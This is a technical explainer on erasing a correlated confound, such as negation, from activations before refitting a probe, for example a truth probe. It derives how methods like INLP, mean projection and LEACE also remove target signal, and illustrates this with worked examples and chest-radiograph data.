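# Losing the Target Concept When Erasing a Correlated Confound from Probe Data

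## What a probe, a confound and an erasure are

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from the internal numbers of a neural network. Researchers commonly use probes to find out what a language model represents, such as the grammatical role of a word or whether a statement is false. But a probe can score well by detecting some other property of the text that correlates with the concept. One common remedy is to delete that property from the numbers before training the probe, but this can also delete part of the concept being studied.

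Suppose someone trains a probe to separate true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Truth is the target, the concept the probe should read, and W=1 marks a true statement. Polarity, whether a statement is affirmative or negated, is the confound, a nuisance concept the probe might use instead of the target. Z=1 marks a negated statement. With only those two kinds of sentence, every affirmative statement is true and every negated one is false, so a probe could get every answer right by detecting the word "not", without any information about geography. Adding "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan" helps, but it removes the problem entirely only if all four kinds are equally common.

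The target and the confound are often correlated. Suppose 80 of 100 affirmative statements are true but only 20 of 100 negated ones are. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this association with β, the share of W=1 among items with Z=1 minus its share among items with Z=0. Here β is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Answering "true" to every affirmative statement and "false" to every negated one is right 80 percent of the time, so training on these data favors a probe that includes this shortcut.

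### Reading a concept from activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation for every token, which is a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers). Each activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used almost the same example as the one above. They took statements about the locations of world cities, made negated versions by adding "not", ran both through the model LLaMA-13B, and kept the layer-13 activation at the full stop that ends each statement.

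A linear probe turns an activation h into a score, a·h + b, by multiplying each number in h by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. A score above zero counts as "true". The weights a form a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far the activation lies along it. Logistic regression, the usual way to find the weights, minimizes a penalty for wrong answers and low-confidence ones. Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler method, the mass-mean probe, whose direction runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones.

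Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn true statement scores higher than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting half. It does not depend on a cut-off between "true" and "false". Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the imagined dataset, scoring statements by polarity alone gives 0.8.

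### Three ways to erase a confound

Erasure is a transformation of the activations meant to make a concept unpredictable from them. It is also used outside truth probing. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) apply it to document embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole text. These vectors also encode language and source, so a search or clustering can sort documents by where they came from instead of what they are about.

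The basic erasure operation is projection, which replaces each activation h with h' = h − (h·w)w, where w is a unit vector. This subtracts the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged, so the activations no longer vary in that direction.

Two dimensions are enough to see how the methods differ. Let the horizontal coordinate be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the vertical coordinate +1 for negated statements and −1 for affirmative ones. The four kinds of statement then sit at the corners of a square. (In real models part of the truth signal also flips with polarity, which this picture leaves out.)

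*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) started the current line of methods with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the confound and projects out its direction, so that the classifier gives every activation the same score. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, projects out that direction too, and continues until a new classifier does no better than guessing the majority class. INLP repeats this step because several directions can each capture part of a concept. For a binary confound, each round removes one dimension.

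On the square, a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from both groups picks the vertical direction, so the first round flattens the square onto the horizontal axis and leaves only truth. But with the 80/20 split, truth still predicts polarity 80 percent of the time, so INLP does not stop. The second round finds and deletes the horizontal direction too, which moves every point to the centre. This example is exaggerated, since real activations have far more than two dimensions, but the stopping rule is the same.

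A classifier of that kind takes its direction from the points at the outer edge of each group. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out that most of the points inside may therefore stay separable after the projection. Their alternative, mean projection, takes the difference between the two groups' average activations and projects out that direction once, which makes the averages coincide. In the imagined dataset, the affirmative average is (0.6, −1) and the negated average is (−0.6, 1). The line between them slants because most affirmative statements are true and most negated ones are false, and mean projection collapses the square along that line.

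*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that if the groups have the same average activation, no linear classifier can predict the confound better than a constant answer under any convex loss (the family of penalties that includes logistic regression's). The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. The converse also holds, so if no linear classifier beats a constant answer under these losses, the averages must be equal. This state is called linear guardedness, and it is equivalent to zero covariance between the confound label and every coordinate of the activations.

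Many erasures satisfy the condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift). It works as follows:

1. Subtract the overall mean μ and whiten the data, that is, rescale them so that they vary equally in all directions and no two coordinates correlate.
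2. Find the direction along which the whitened data covary with the confound. A binary confound has only one.
3. Project that direction out, then undo the whitening and add the mean back.

The formula for LEACE is r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and P projects onto the direction from step 2. In the original space, LEACE moves points along the same slanted direction as mean projection, but they stop on a different line. Mean projection moves each point to the line at right angles to the slant, while LEACE uses the line that minimizes the average squared move. On the square, that line is the horizontal axis, and the average squared move is 1.36, compared with 1.53 for mean projection.

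| Statement | Share of data | Before (truth, polarity) | Position on the remaining line, mean projection | Position on the remaining line, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 40% | (1, −1) | 0.34 | 0.4 |
| Paris is in Japan | 10% | (−1, −1) | −1.37 | −1.6 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 10% | (1, 1) | 1.37 | 1.6 |
| Paris is not in France | 40% | (−1, 1) | −0.34 | −0.4 |

A concept can be guarded and still be predictable from a linear score. In each of the last two columns, the affirmative and negated statements both average exactly zero, yet a cut at zero still sorts 80 percent of the statements correctly by polarity. Logistic regression will not find that cut, because its loss is lowest when the weights are zero. Ravfogel and colleagues originally defined guardedness in terms of accuracy, which would rule the cut out. He and colleagues similarly point out that a linear score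 can have an informative AUROC even when the group means are equal, although a probe fitted to optimality on the same data gets exactly 0.5. The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers and the data used to fit the eraser, so a small neural network may still recover polarity.

### What the refitted probe should show

Refitting means training a new target probe on the activations after erasure instead of reusing the old probe. Ravfogel and colleagues already did a version of this for fair classification. They froze a trained network, inserted the erasure before its last layer, and retrained only that layer, so it learned from activations with no linear information about the protected attribute.

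Experimenters hope for a similar result with a truth probe. If the new probe can no longer use polarity and still separates true statements from false ones, then the activations encode more about truth than whether a statement contains "not". One reason to check this is that some earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not", as Marks and Tegmark recount. Those failures suggest that the probes had learned features that merely correlated with truth in their training data.

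Reusing the old probe after an erasure would test only whether the information is still where that probe reads it, and the information may remain elsewhere in the activation. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose an activation holds the same binary label twice, h = (y, y), and the old probe uses the first copy. Projecting out the first coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe can no longer predict the label, but a refitted probe reads the second copy perfectly.

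Refitting also removes some differences between erasers. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear probe refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after either, provided its loss has a unique minimum. The last two columns of the table list the same positions on different scales, so a refitted probe can make the same predictions by rescaling its weight. For such a probe, only the deleted direction matters, but where the points land also matters if someone keeps the old probe or adds regularisation.

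### A lost shortcut or a lost signal

Suppose a truth probe is 90 percent accurate before the erasure and 75 percent accurate when refitted afterward. The old probe may have relied on polarity as a shortcut that the erasure removed, in which case 75 percent is the better measure of how well a probe can detect truth. Or the old probe may have detected truth all along, and the erasure destroyed some of the information about truth. Both could also be partly right, and the two accuracies alone are not enough to tell which explanation holds.

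Collateral loss is target signal that the erasure removes along with the confound. Losing a shortcut doesn't count, because the experimenter wanted to remove it. In the square, a probe that reads only the vertical coordinate relies on a shortcut. It scores 80 percent before the erasure and has nothing to read once polarity is gone, as intended. A probe that reads only the horizontal coordinate never used polarity, so any signal it loses is collateral loss. Before the erasure, true and false statements are two units apart on that coordinate. After mean projection, the two most common kinds of statement, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", are only 0.69 apart. Real activations scatter around such points, so these two groups would begin to overlap, and even the best refitted probe would misclassify some of the statements.

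Mistaking one loss for the other leads to a wrong conclusion about the model. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, give an example with INLP in which one coordinate represents a person's profession, another represents gender, and a profession classifier puts no weight on gender. The gender classifier that INLP trains also puts weight on profession, because this widens its margin. Projecting out that classifier's direction mixes the two coordinates, so two people with the same profession can end up on opposite sides of the profession boundary, and accuracy falls. Amnesic probing, which erases a property and takes the drop in performance as a sign of reliance on it, would then suggest that the profession classifier had used gender. Refitting can repair the mixing to some extent, but it cannot recover signal that the projection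 has deleted. To avoid the same wrong conclusion, Haghighatkhah and colleagues want an eraser used for probing to leave everything else in place.

Collateral loss has two sources, one of which is correlation in the data. In the 80/20 dataset, truth and polarity lie on perpendicular axes, so the slant comes entirely from the uneven mix of statements. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the group averages would differ only vertically, and mean projection would leave truth untouched. How the slant grows with β can be derived with short algebra.

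The other source is geometric overlap, meaning that the target and confound directions are not at right angles, which can happen even when the labels are independent. Marks and Tegmark note that this may be the typical case, since a model that represents more features than it has dimensions cannot keep them all perpendicular. A four-point example in *LEACE* illustrates the overlap if its first feature is read as truth. Truth and polarity are independent, and each is +1 or −1. The first coordinate is truth, and the second is truth plus polarity. The polarity direction therefore lies along the second coordinate, and the truth direction is at 45 degrees to it. Mean projection deletes the second coordinate, which reduces the distance between the false and true averages from 2.83 to 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which keeps the distance at 2.83 and changes the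 points less, with a mean squared change of 1 instead of 2. The copy adds no information, however. A refitted probe loses nothing under either method in this noise-free example. But if each coordinate has some noise, the original second coordinate provides an additional, less precise measurement of truth, which no eraser that deletes the polarity direction can recover.

An experimenter can bring β to zero by balancing the four kinds of statement, but this doesn't change the angle between the two directions, which comes from the model.

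## Theory: how target signal enters the erased direction

In the 80/20 dataset, the uneven mix of statements tilted the line between the affirmative and negated averages toward the truth axis, so mean projection deleted part of the truth signal along with polarity. A simple model gives the size of the tilt for any correlation. Write an item's activation as

x = aW + bZ + noise

W and Z are the target and confound labels, each 0 or 1. The vector a is what truth adds to the activation, and the vector b is what negation adds. These are unrelated to the weights a and constant b of a probe. The noise has mean zero and does not depend on either label. The algebra for this model, including the worked example and the two edge cases, was derived for this report, while the theorems that follow are published results.

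### The mean difference between confound groups

Let π₁ be the share of true statements among the negated ones and π₀ the share among the affirmative ones, so that β = π₁ − π₀. The noise drops out of the averages:

- The average negated statement is at π₁a + b.
- The average affirmative statement is at π₀a.
- The difference is b + (π₁ − π₀)a = b + βa.

We can check this on the 80/20 dataset, where a = (2, 0), b = (0, 2) and β = −0.6. The difference is then (−1.2, 2), which equals the step from the affirmative average (0.6, −1) to the negated average (−0.6, 1).

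*LEACE* proves that an affine map achieves linear guardedness if and only if its matrix sends the covariance between the activations and the confound to zero. For a binary confound, that covariance is p(1 − p)(b + βa), where p is the share of items with Z=1. Every affine eraser that equalizes the group averages therefore deletes the direction b + βa, which contains some of a unless β is zero.

How much target signal goes with it depends on the relative lengths of a and b. Suppose they are at right angles and the noise is equally strong in every direction. The part of a that survives is the part perpendicular to b + βa, and its length is

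|a| / √(1 + (β|a|/|b|)²)

Erasing a weakly represented confound therefore removes more of the target than erasing a strongly represented one. With |a| = 2 and β = 0.2, erasing a confound of length 2 keeps 98 percent of the target's length, but erasing one of length 0.5 keeps only 78 percent. This is because the correlated target makes up a larger share of the mean difference when the confound is weak, which moves the mean difference further from b. If the noise varies by direction, the same formula holds after rescaling the space to make the noise equal in all directions, provided a and b are at right angles in the rescaled space.

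### The same result without the additive model

Real activations need not be a sum of two shifts. He and colleagues use the law of total covariance, which holds for any activations, to split the erased direction into parts:

Cov(x, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of true statements. For true statements, c₁ is the covariance between activation and polarity, ρ₁ is the share that are negated, and μ₁ is the mean activation. The symbols c₀, ρ₀ and μ₀ are the same quantities for false statements.

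The terms with c₀ and c₁ come from comparing negated with affirmative statements of the same truth value, so they contain no difference between true and false. The last term, which He et al. call the W-mediated component, consists only of that difference. It points from the average false statement to the average true one and grows with the association between the labels. An experimenter who has both labels can compute all three terms before erasing anything and see how much of the direction to be erased comes from the target.

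For the additive model, the three terms add up to p(1 − p)(b + βa). With a = (2, 0), b = (0, 2), both labels balanced, and β = 0.8, the terms with c₀ and c₁ together give (0, 0.18) and the W-mediated component is (0.4, 0.32), for a sum of (0.4, 0.5). Most of the erased direction therefore comes from comparing true statements with false ones, even though the network represents the two concepts equally strongly and at right angles. Part of the W-mediated component points along the polarity axis because true statements in these data are mostly negated, so their average includes some polarity.

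The general formula also covers interactions, where the confound changes how the network represents the target. Adding a term gWZ to the model changes the mean difference to b + βa + π₁g, so setting β to zero no longer guarantees that the erased direction is free of target signal. For example, suppose a feature v is +1 for true and −1 for false in affirmative statements, and the reverse in negated ones. If half of the statements in each group are true, the feature averages zero in both groups and does not contribute to the mean difference. If 80 percent are true in each group, β is still zero, but the feature averages 0.6 in affirmative statements and −0.6 in negated ones. The eraser then deletes part of a direction that encodes whether a statement is true. For this kind of signal, a safe design has equal numbers of true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated statements,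 which is a stronger condition than independent labels.

### A worked example

We keep the same numbers and assume the noise is normal with variance 1 in each coordinate. With β = 0.8 and balanced labels, 90 percent of negated statements are true and 10 percent of affirmative ones are. True negated and false affirmative statements each make up 45 percent of the data, and the other two kinds make up 5 percent each.

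If two normal scores have variance 1 and averages g apart, a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one with probability Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Before erasure, the horizontal coordinate separates true from false by 2 and ignores polarity, so its AUROC is Φ(1.41) = 0.92 at any correlation. The erasure then changes this as follows:

1. The mean difference is (0, 2) + 0.8 × (2, 0) = (1.6, 2), which has length 2.56.
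2. The only direction left is perpendicular to it, (2, −1.6)/2.56 = (0.78, −0.62).
3. A refitted probe must therefore use the score s = 0.78x₁ − 0.62x₂ or a rescaled version of it. The noise in s still has variance 1.
4. Truth now adds 0.78 × 2 = 1.56 to the score, down from 2. Negation adds −0.62 × 2 = −1.25.
5. The average scores are 1.56 for true affirmative statements, 0.31 for true negated ones, 0 for false affirmative ones and −1.25 for false negated ones.

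The two polarity groups have equal averages, as guardedness requires. The average is 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × (−1.25) = 0.16 for negated statements and 0.1 × 1.56 = 0.16 for affirmative ones.

AUROC compares every true statement with every false one, so it is a weighted average over four kinds of pair:

| True statement | False statement | Gap in average score | AUROC for these pairs | Share of pairs, β = 0.8 | Share of pairs, balanced |
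|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | Affirmative | 0.31 | 0.587 | 81% | 25% |
| Negated | Negated | 1.56 | 0.865 | 9% | 25% |
| Affirmative | Affirmative | 1.56 | 0.865 | 9% | 25% |
| Affirmative | Negated | 2.81 | 0.977 | 1% | 25% |

On equally correlated data, the total is 0.81 × 0.587 + 0.18 × 0.865 + 0.01 × 0.977 = 0.64. On balanced data, it is 0.25 × 0.587 + 0.5 × 0.865 + 0.25 × 0.977 = 0.82. The retained fraction is AUROC above chance after erasure divided by AUROC above chance before erasure. With the same eraser and probe, it is 34 percent on correlated data and 77 percent on balanced data.

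The separation between true and false statements of the same polarity shrinks from 2 to 1.56, which lowers the AUROC by 0.06. This loss is permanent because the projection has deleted that part of the signal. The rest of the drop comes from the offset of −1.25 that negation now adds to the score. The offset pushes true negated statements down toward false affirmative ones, and these pairings make up 81 percent of all true-false pairs in the correlated data. Someone who knew each statement's polarity could reverse this second loss by adding 1.25 to the scores of the negated statements.

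Smaller correlations do much less damage:

| β | Separation left (2 before) | AUROC, equally correlated data | AUROC, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 1.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 1.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 1.71 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The experimenter would probably not see the 0.92, because a probe trained on the correlated data before erasure also uses polarity. A linear discriminant (the direction that best separates the class averages relative to the spread within each class) scores 0.96 on data with β = 0.8 and 0.86 on balanced data. Only the fall from 0.96 to 0.92 comes from losing the shortcut, but the experimenter would see a fall from 0.96 to 0.64 and might conclude that most of the probe's performance came from the shortcut.

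If the eraser is fit on balanced data instead, β = 0 and the mean difference is b = (0, 2), so the eraser deletes the vertical coordinate. The horizontal coordinate is unchanged, so no target signal is lost and the refitted probe scores 0.92 on both balanced and correlated data.

But this eraser does not guard polarity on the correlated data. The activations still encode truth, which predicts polarity, so the horizontal coordinate ranks negated above affirmative statements with an AUROC of 0.84. He and colleagues call this kind of inference imputation and prove an upper bound for it. If the activations contain no information about the confound beyond what the target label gives, no score can predict the confound with an AUROC above 0.5 + |β|/2, which is 0.9 here. An AUROC of 0.84 would be a problem for someone who wants to hide polarity, but an experimenter should expect it from a probe that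 detects only truth, because truth and polarity are associated in those data.

### When the network does not represent the confound

Suppose b = 0, so the network doesn't encode the confound. This could happen if the confound is a fact about how the researchers assembled the dataset. The mean difference between the groups is then βa, which comes entirely from the target. For any nonzero β, the erased direction is therefore the target direction, and a refitted linear probe falls to chance. Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for erasers that train a confound classifier. The classifier can put weight on target features even when the confound's own features are sufficient.

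"However small" is true only with unlimited data. The eraser has to estimate the mean difference from n items, and by an approximation that He and colleagues use, the squared length of the estimation error is about d/(np(1 − p)) in d dimensions with unit noise. The share of the target's squared length that projection removes is then roughly

β²|a|² / (β²|a|² + d/(np(1 − p)))

With 4,096 dimensions, 10,000 statements (half of them negated), and |a| = 2, the estimate at β = 0.1 is nearly all noise, and the separation falls only from 2 to about 1.98. At β = 0.8 it falls to about 1.25. With 100,000 statements, it falls to about 1.79 even at β = 0.1. More data lowers the separation further here because the eraser estimates the wrong direction more precisely.

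If the network does not represent the confound, there is no confound signal to erase. The decomposition shows this before any erasure, because c₀ and c₁ are zero apart from sampling error and only the W-mediated component remains.

### When the directions overlap in balanced data

In the other edge case, β = 0 but a and b meet at an angle θ. The mean difference is exactly b, so correlation plays no role. Orthogonal projection removes the part of the target vector a that lies along b, which has length |a| cos θ, and leaves the perpendicular part, which has length |a| sin θ. At 45 degrees, this reduces a target separation of 2 to 1.41.

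This makes the loss look larger than it is for a refitted probe, which should be compared with a linear probe on the original activations. That probe could not make full use of the part along b either, since polarity also moves the activation in that direction. Let σ² be the noise variance and let v = p(1 − p)|b|² be the extra variance that polarity adds along b. Perpendicular to b there is only the noise. For the linear discriminant, the squared separation in units of its own spread is

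- |a|² sin²θ/σ² + |a|² cos²θ/(σ² + v) before erasure
- |a|² sin²θ/σ² after erasure

Erasure removes only the term with v in its denominator, and that term is close to zero when the confound's variance far exceeds the noise. With |a| = 2, unit noise and an angle of 45 degrees, erasure lowers the AUROC on balanced data from 0.89 to 0.84 if |b| = 2. If |b| = 10, it lowers the AUROC from 0.846 to 0.841, because the original probe already put almost no weight on the part along b. So for a linear probe, the loss from overlap is largest when the confound is weak, as is the loss from correlation.

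### Why a different eraser does not help a refitted probe

For a linear probe refitted without regularisation, LEACE saves no more target signal than mean projection does, even though it makes the smallest possible edit. This follows from a theorem by Holstege and colleagues, which shows that such a probe makes identical predictions after any two projections with the same kernel, the set of directions that a projection sends to zero.

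The proof uses the fact that the two projections have the same kernel. If two activations land on the same point under one projection, their difference lies in this kernel, so they also land on the same point under the other. There is therefore an invertible linear map between the two sets of projected activations, and any probe weights for one set have a counterpart for the other that gives every item the same score. The two probes can reach the same lowest loss, and if only one set of weights reaches it, their predictions are identical on new items as well as on the training data.

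For a binary confound, the kernel of both LEACE and mean projection is the single direction b + βa. Every affine eraser that achieves linear guardedness must include this direction in its kernel, so none can allow a refitted linear probe to perform better. The losses in the worked example therefore come from the data and the decision to equalize the group averages.

By a theorem of Holstege and colleagues, choosing LEACE or spectral attribute removal makes no difference to a probe refitted without regularisation, though one of their own measurements can easily suggest that it does. They trained the language model BERT to recognize biographies of professors and erased gender from its activations, in a sample where 90 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women were professors. This gives β = 0.8, as in the worked example. They then measured how much of the covariance between the activations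 and the profession label survived. In squared length, 7 percent was left after LEACE and 0.1 percent, seventy times less, after spectral attribute removal, which is the same as mean projection for a binary concept.

The same measure also exaggerates the loss. In the worked example, only about 5 percent of the squared covariance remains, even though the separation within each polarity falls only from 2 to 1.56. Most true statements in those data are negated, and the new offset shifts negated statements down, so the overall averages for true and false statements move close together.

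The theorem does not apply exactly when the logistic regression is regularised. Researchers add regularisation when a linear boundary can separate the training data perfectly, because there is then no single best set of weights, and larger weights always lower the loss further. Such a boundary normally exists when the activations have more dimensions than there are training items. The theorem may still be a good approximation in these cases. Holstege and colleagues compared their eraser, SPLICE, with LEACE and spectral attribute removal at several fixed penalty strengths. All three have the same kernel, and at the weakest penalties the differences in accuracy were indistinguishable from zero. The theorem also does not cover methods such as INLP when they delete several directions, because their kernel is then different.

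### Why a guarded score still contains the confound

In the worked example, the refitted probe gave negated statements lower scores than affirmative ones with the same truth value. He and colleagues prove that something like this has to happen. Their Proposition 1 assumes that β is not zero and that the activations are linearly guarded. No linear score can then have both of these properties:

- Its average differs between true and false statements.
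- Among statements with the same truth value, its average is the same for both polarities.

Suppose the average score depends only on truth and is g₁ for true statements and g₀ for false ones. The average for a polarity group is then g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀), where π is the share of true statements in that group. The two groups' averages differ by β(g₁ − g₀), where β is the difference in π between the groups. Guardedness requires the averages to be equal, so if β is nonzero, g₁ must equal g₀ and the average score carries no information about truth.

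A score that depends only on truth would thus violate guardedness, because it would be higher on average in whichever group has more true statements. The eraser has to cancel that difference, so the refitted probe can keep its truth signal only by treating the two polarities differently. In the worked example, the offset of −1.25 cancels the difference. Among true statements alone, or false statements alone, this offset lets the erased score separate negated from affirmative statements with an AUROC of 0.81. The refitted probe therefore still depends on polarity, in the direction opposite to the original shortcut, which is a problem for anyone who erased polarity to get a probe that ignores it.

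The proposition makes no assumption about the noise and does not require the additive model. It requires exact guardedness, which holds on the data used to fit the eraser but only approximately on new data. It concerns averages, so it does not imply that the probe makes more mistakes. In the 80/20 square without noise, all true statements have erased positions above zero and all false statements have erased positions below zero, so a probe can still classify every statement correctly even though the score depends on polarity.

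When β = 0, the proposition no longer rules out a clean score, but it does not guarantee one. He and colleagues give the example of two independent, evenly split labels and a representation that records only whether they differ. The representation is independent of the confound, but anyone who also knows the target can work out the confound from it.

### Predicting the cost

To turn the offset into a loss of AUROC, He and colleagues add assumptions about the distribution of the score. Their Corollary 1 takes it to be normal within each of the four kinds of item, with the same variance in all four. Let Δ be the distance between the true and false averages within a polarity, in standard deviations, and assume for now that it is the same for both polarities. Guardedness then forces an offset of −βΔ between the polarity groups. The AUROC for pairs of different polarity is

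- Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) for a true negated and a false affirmative statement
- Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2) for a true affirmative and a false negated statement

The AUROC for pairs with the same polarity stays at Φ(Δ/√2). For positive β, the mixed pairs that follow the association lose separation, and these are always the more common kind of mixed pair. As β approaches 1, their AUROC approaches chance. The corollary also covers unequal separations. If the separation is Δ₁ for negated statements and Δ₀ for affirmative ones, the offset is π₀Δ₀ − π₁Δ₁.

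The worked example satisfies these assumptions, and substituting Δ = 1.56 and β = 0.8 reproduces the table of pairs. The formula also shows how strongly a network must represent the target to avoid the loss. If a and b both have length 10 instead of 2, the target axis has an AUROC of almost exactly 1 before erasure, but the refitted probe reaches only 0.89 on data with β = 0.8. At length 20, it reaches 0.99.

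The value of Δ after erasure is known only once the erasure has been done. To forecast the result, He and colleagues use the separation within each group before erasure and assume that the eraser leaves it unchanged. This assumption fails in the worked example, where the separation falls from 2 to 1.56. A forecast with Δ = 2 therefore slightly overestimates the AUROC on the correlated data, giving 0.67 instead of 0.64.

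The other assumptions held up well in a simulation by He and colleagues. They generated 40,000 activations in 64 dimensions and varied the correlation, the angle between the target and confound directions, and the number of extra random directions removed. With the separations after erasure as inputs, the formula predicted the loss on mixed pairs with an average error of 0.003 and a largest error of 0.011. Heavy-tailed noise, skewed noise and interactions between the labels barely changed these errors.

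Small samples were a bigger problem. With about 31 items per dimension, the formula overestimated the loss by 0.017 to 0.029, because guardedness on the fitting data carried over only partly to new data. Adding the measured difference between the group averages to the offset reduced the error to at most 0.003. Truth-probe datasets often have far fewer than 31 statements per dimension, so the uncorrected formula should be less accurate for them. He and colleagues also tested the formula against measured losses on face images and chest radiographs.

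### What nonlinear probes escape

Linear guardedness puts no constraint on nonlinear scores, so a small neural network trained on the erased activations may do better than a linear probe. How much better depends on what else the activations contain. In the two-dimensional example it can't do better, because only one coordinate is left and a higher value on it always makes truth more likely. The linear score therefore already ranks the statements as well as any function could.

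Suppose instead that the activations have a third coordinate that is near zero for affirmative statements, and strongly positive for half of the negated ones and strongly negative for the other half. Its average is the same for both polarities, so the eraser doesn't change it. A nonlinear probe can use it to identify negated statements and add the missing 1.25 to their scores. On balanced data, the probe would then reach 0.87, the value for pairs of the same polarity, instead of 0.82. It can't restore the separation of 2, because the eraser deleted that signal. On correlated data, it could also start using polarity as a shortcut again, so a high score for a nonlinear probe after linear erasure does not by itself show that the truth signal survived.

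Overlapping directions can reverse the comparison. With |b| = 10 and an angle of 45 degrees, erasure barely lowered a linear probe's AUROC, but it deleted target signal that only a nonlinear probe could use. Polarity is so easy to read in those activations that the nonlinear probe could identify it first, subtract b from the negated statements and then use the full length of a, for an AUROC of about 0.92. After the erasure, only the perpendicular part of a remains, and the nonlinear probe reaches 0.84, the same as the linear probe.

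A stronger eraser might make the activations independent of the confound, so that no probe can predict it. The same conflict then applies to nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. In the second part of Proposition 1, He and colleagues prove for this case that if β is not zero, any score that carries information about the target must also carry information about the confound among items with the same target label.

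*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives a lower bound on the errors. The setting is fair classification, where the confound is membership of a protected group. If a classifier's answers are independent of the group, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least |β|, the difference between the groups' real shares of true statements. Independence means the classifier calls the same share r of statements true in both groups. Each group's error rate is at least the gap between r and that group's real share, because r can differ from the real share only if the classifier makes mistakes. The real shares are |β| apart, so the two gaps add up to at least |β|.

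With 90 percent true statements in one group and 10 percent in the other, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 80 percent. If the groups are equally large, no probe can exceed 60 percent accuracy on those data, even if the original activations encoded truth perfectly. Zhao and Gordon also derive bounds for approximate independence, which reduces the conflict but does not remove it. When β = 0, the bound is zero.

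## Evidence from data with natural correlations

According to the algebra, a refitted linear probe should do worst on pairs of items that follow the correlation. He and colleagues tested this on chest radiographs, where the correlation comes from medical practice. Their target is pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse. Their confound is the chest tube doctors insert to drain the air. Earlier pneumothorax classifiers learned to detect the tube, which doesn't help find patients who still need treatment.

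### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The dataset contains 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, on which experts outlined each pneumothorax and chest tube.

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

About 88 percent of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of those without a tube. β is therefore about 0.77, close to the 0.8 in the worked example.

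RAD-DINO, a neural network trained on other chest radiographs, turned each image into an embedding of 768 numbers. He and colleagues fitted LEACE to erase the chest tube concept from these embeddings, refitted the pneumothorax probes on the erased embeddings, and tested them on patients whose data were not used to fit the eraser or the probes. They repeated this five times with different test patients.

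The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while that of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. The linear probe retained 57 percent of its AUROC above the chance level of 0.5, and the MLP retained 95 percent.

Sorting the pairs by chest tube shows where the linear probe lost accuracy. The shares and the last column below follow from the image counts and the published AUROCs:

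| Image with pneumothorax | Image without pneumothorax | Share of pairs | AUROC before | AUROC after | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | No tube | 60% | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.047 |
| Tube | No tube | 39% | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.130 |

In the remaining 1 percent of pairs, the image without a pneumothorax shows a tube. He and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the loss to cross-group pairs, in which one image shows a tube and the other doesn't. Nearly all of these pairs are in the second row. Before the erasure, the probe detected treated pneumothoraces more easily than untreated ones. Afterward, the treated ones were much harder to detect, because guardedness lowers the scores of images with a tube.

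Some of this loss is harmless, since the original probe probably used the tube as a shortcut. If the tube explains the whole difference between 0.949 and 0.886, losing the shortcut lowers AUROC by 0.063 on 39 percent of the pairs, or by 0.024 overall. About 0.15 of the 0.176 loss would remain unexplained. This estimate assumes that treated pneumothoraces would be as visible as untreated ones without the tube. If drainage had already made the treated ones smaller, the shortcut contributed more than this estimate suggests.

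### Why the neural network lost so little

LEACE deletes only one of the 768 dimensions here, so a neural network can use the others to identify images that show a tube and correct for the offset in their scores, as in the earlier example with a third coordinate.

The information needed for the correction was still in the erased embeddings. He and colleagues trained an MLP to detect tubes from the erased embeddings and the diagnosis. Among images with the same diagnosis, it separated those with a tube from those without with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.606 for logistic regression.

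But the MLP pneumothorax probe may also have resumed using the tube as a shortcut. Its score distinguished images with a tube from images without one at an AUROC of 0.880, with higher scores for images with a tube. A score related to the tube only through the diagnosis would have an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.77 × (0.897 − 0.5) = 0.81. So among images with the same diagnosis, the probe's scores varied with the tube or with something that accompanies it, such as the size of the pneumothorax.

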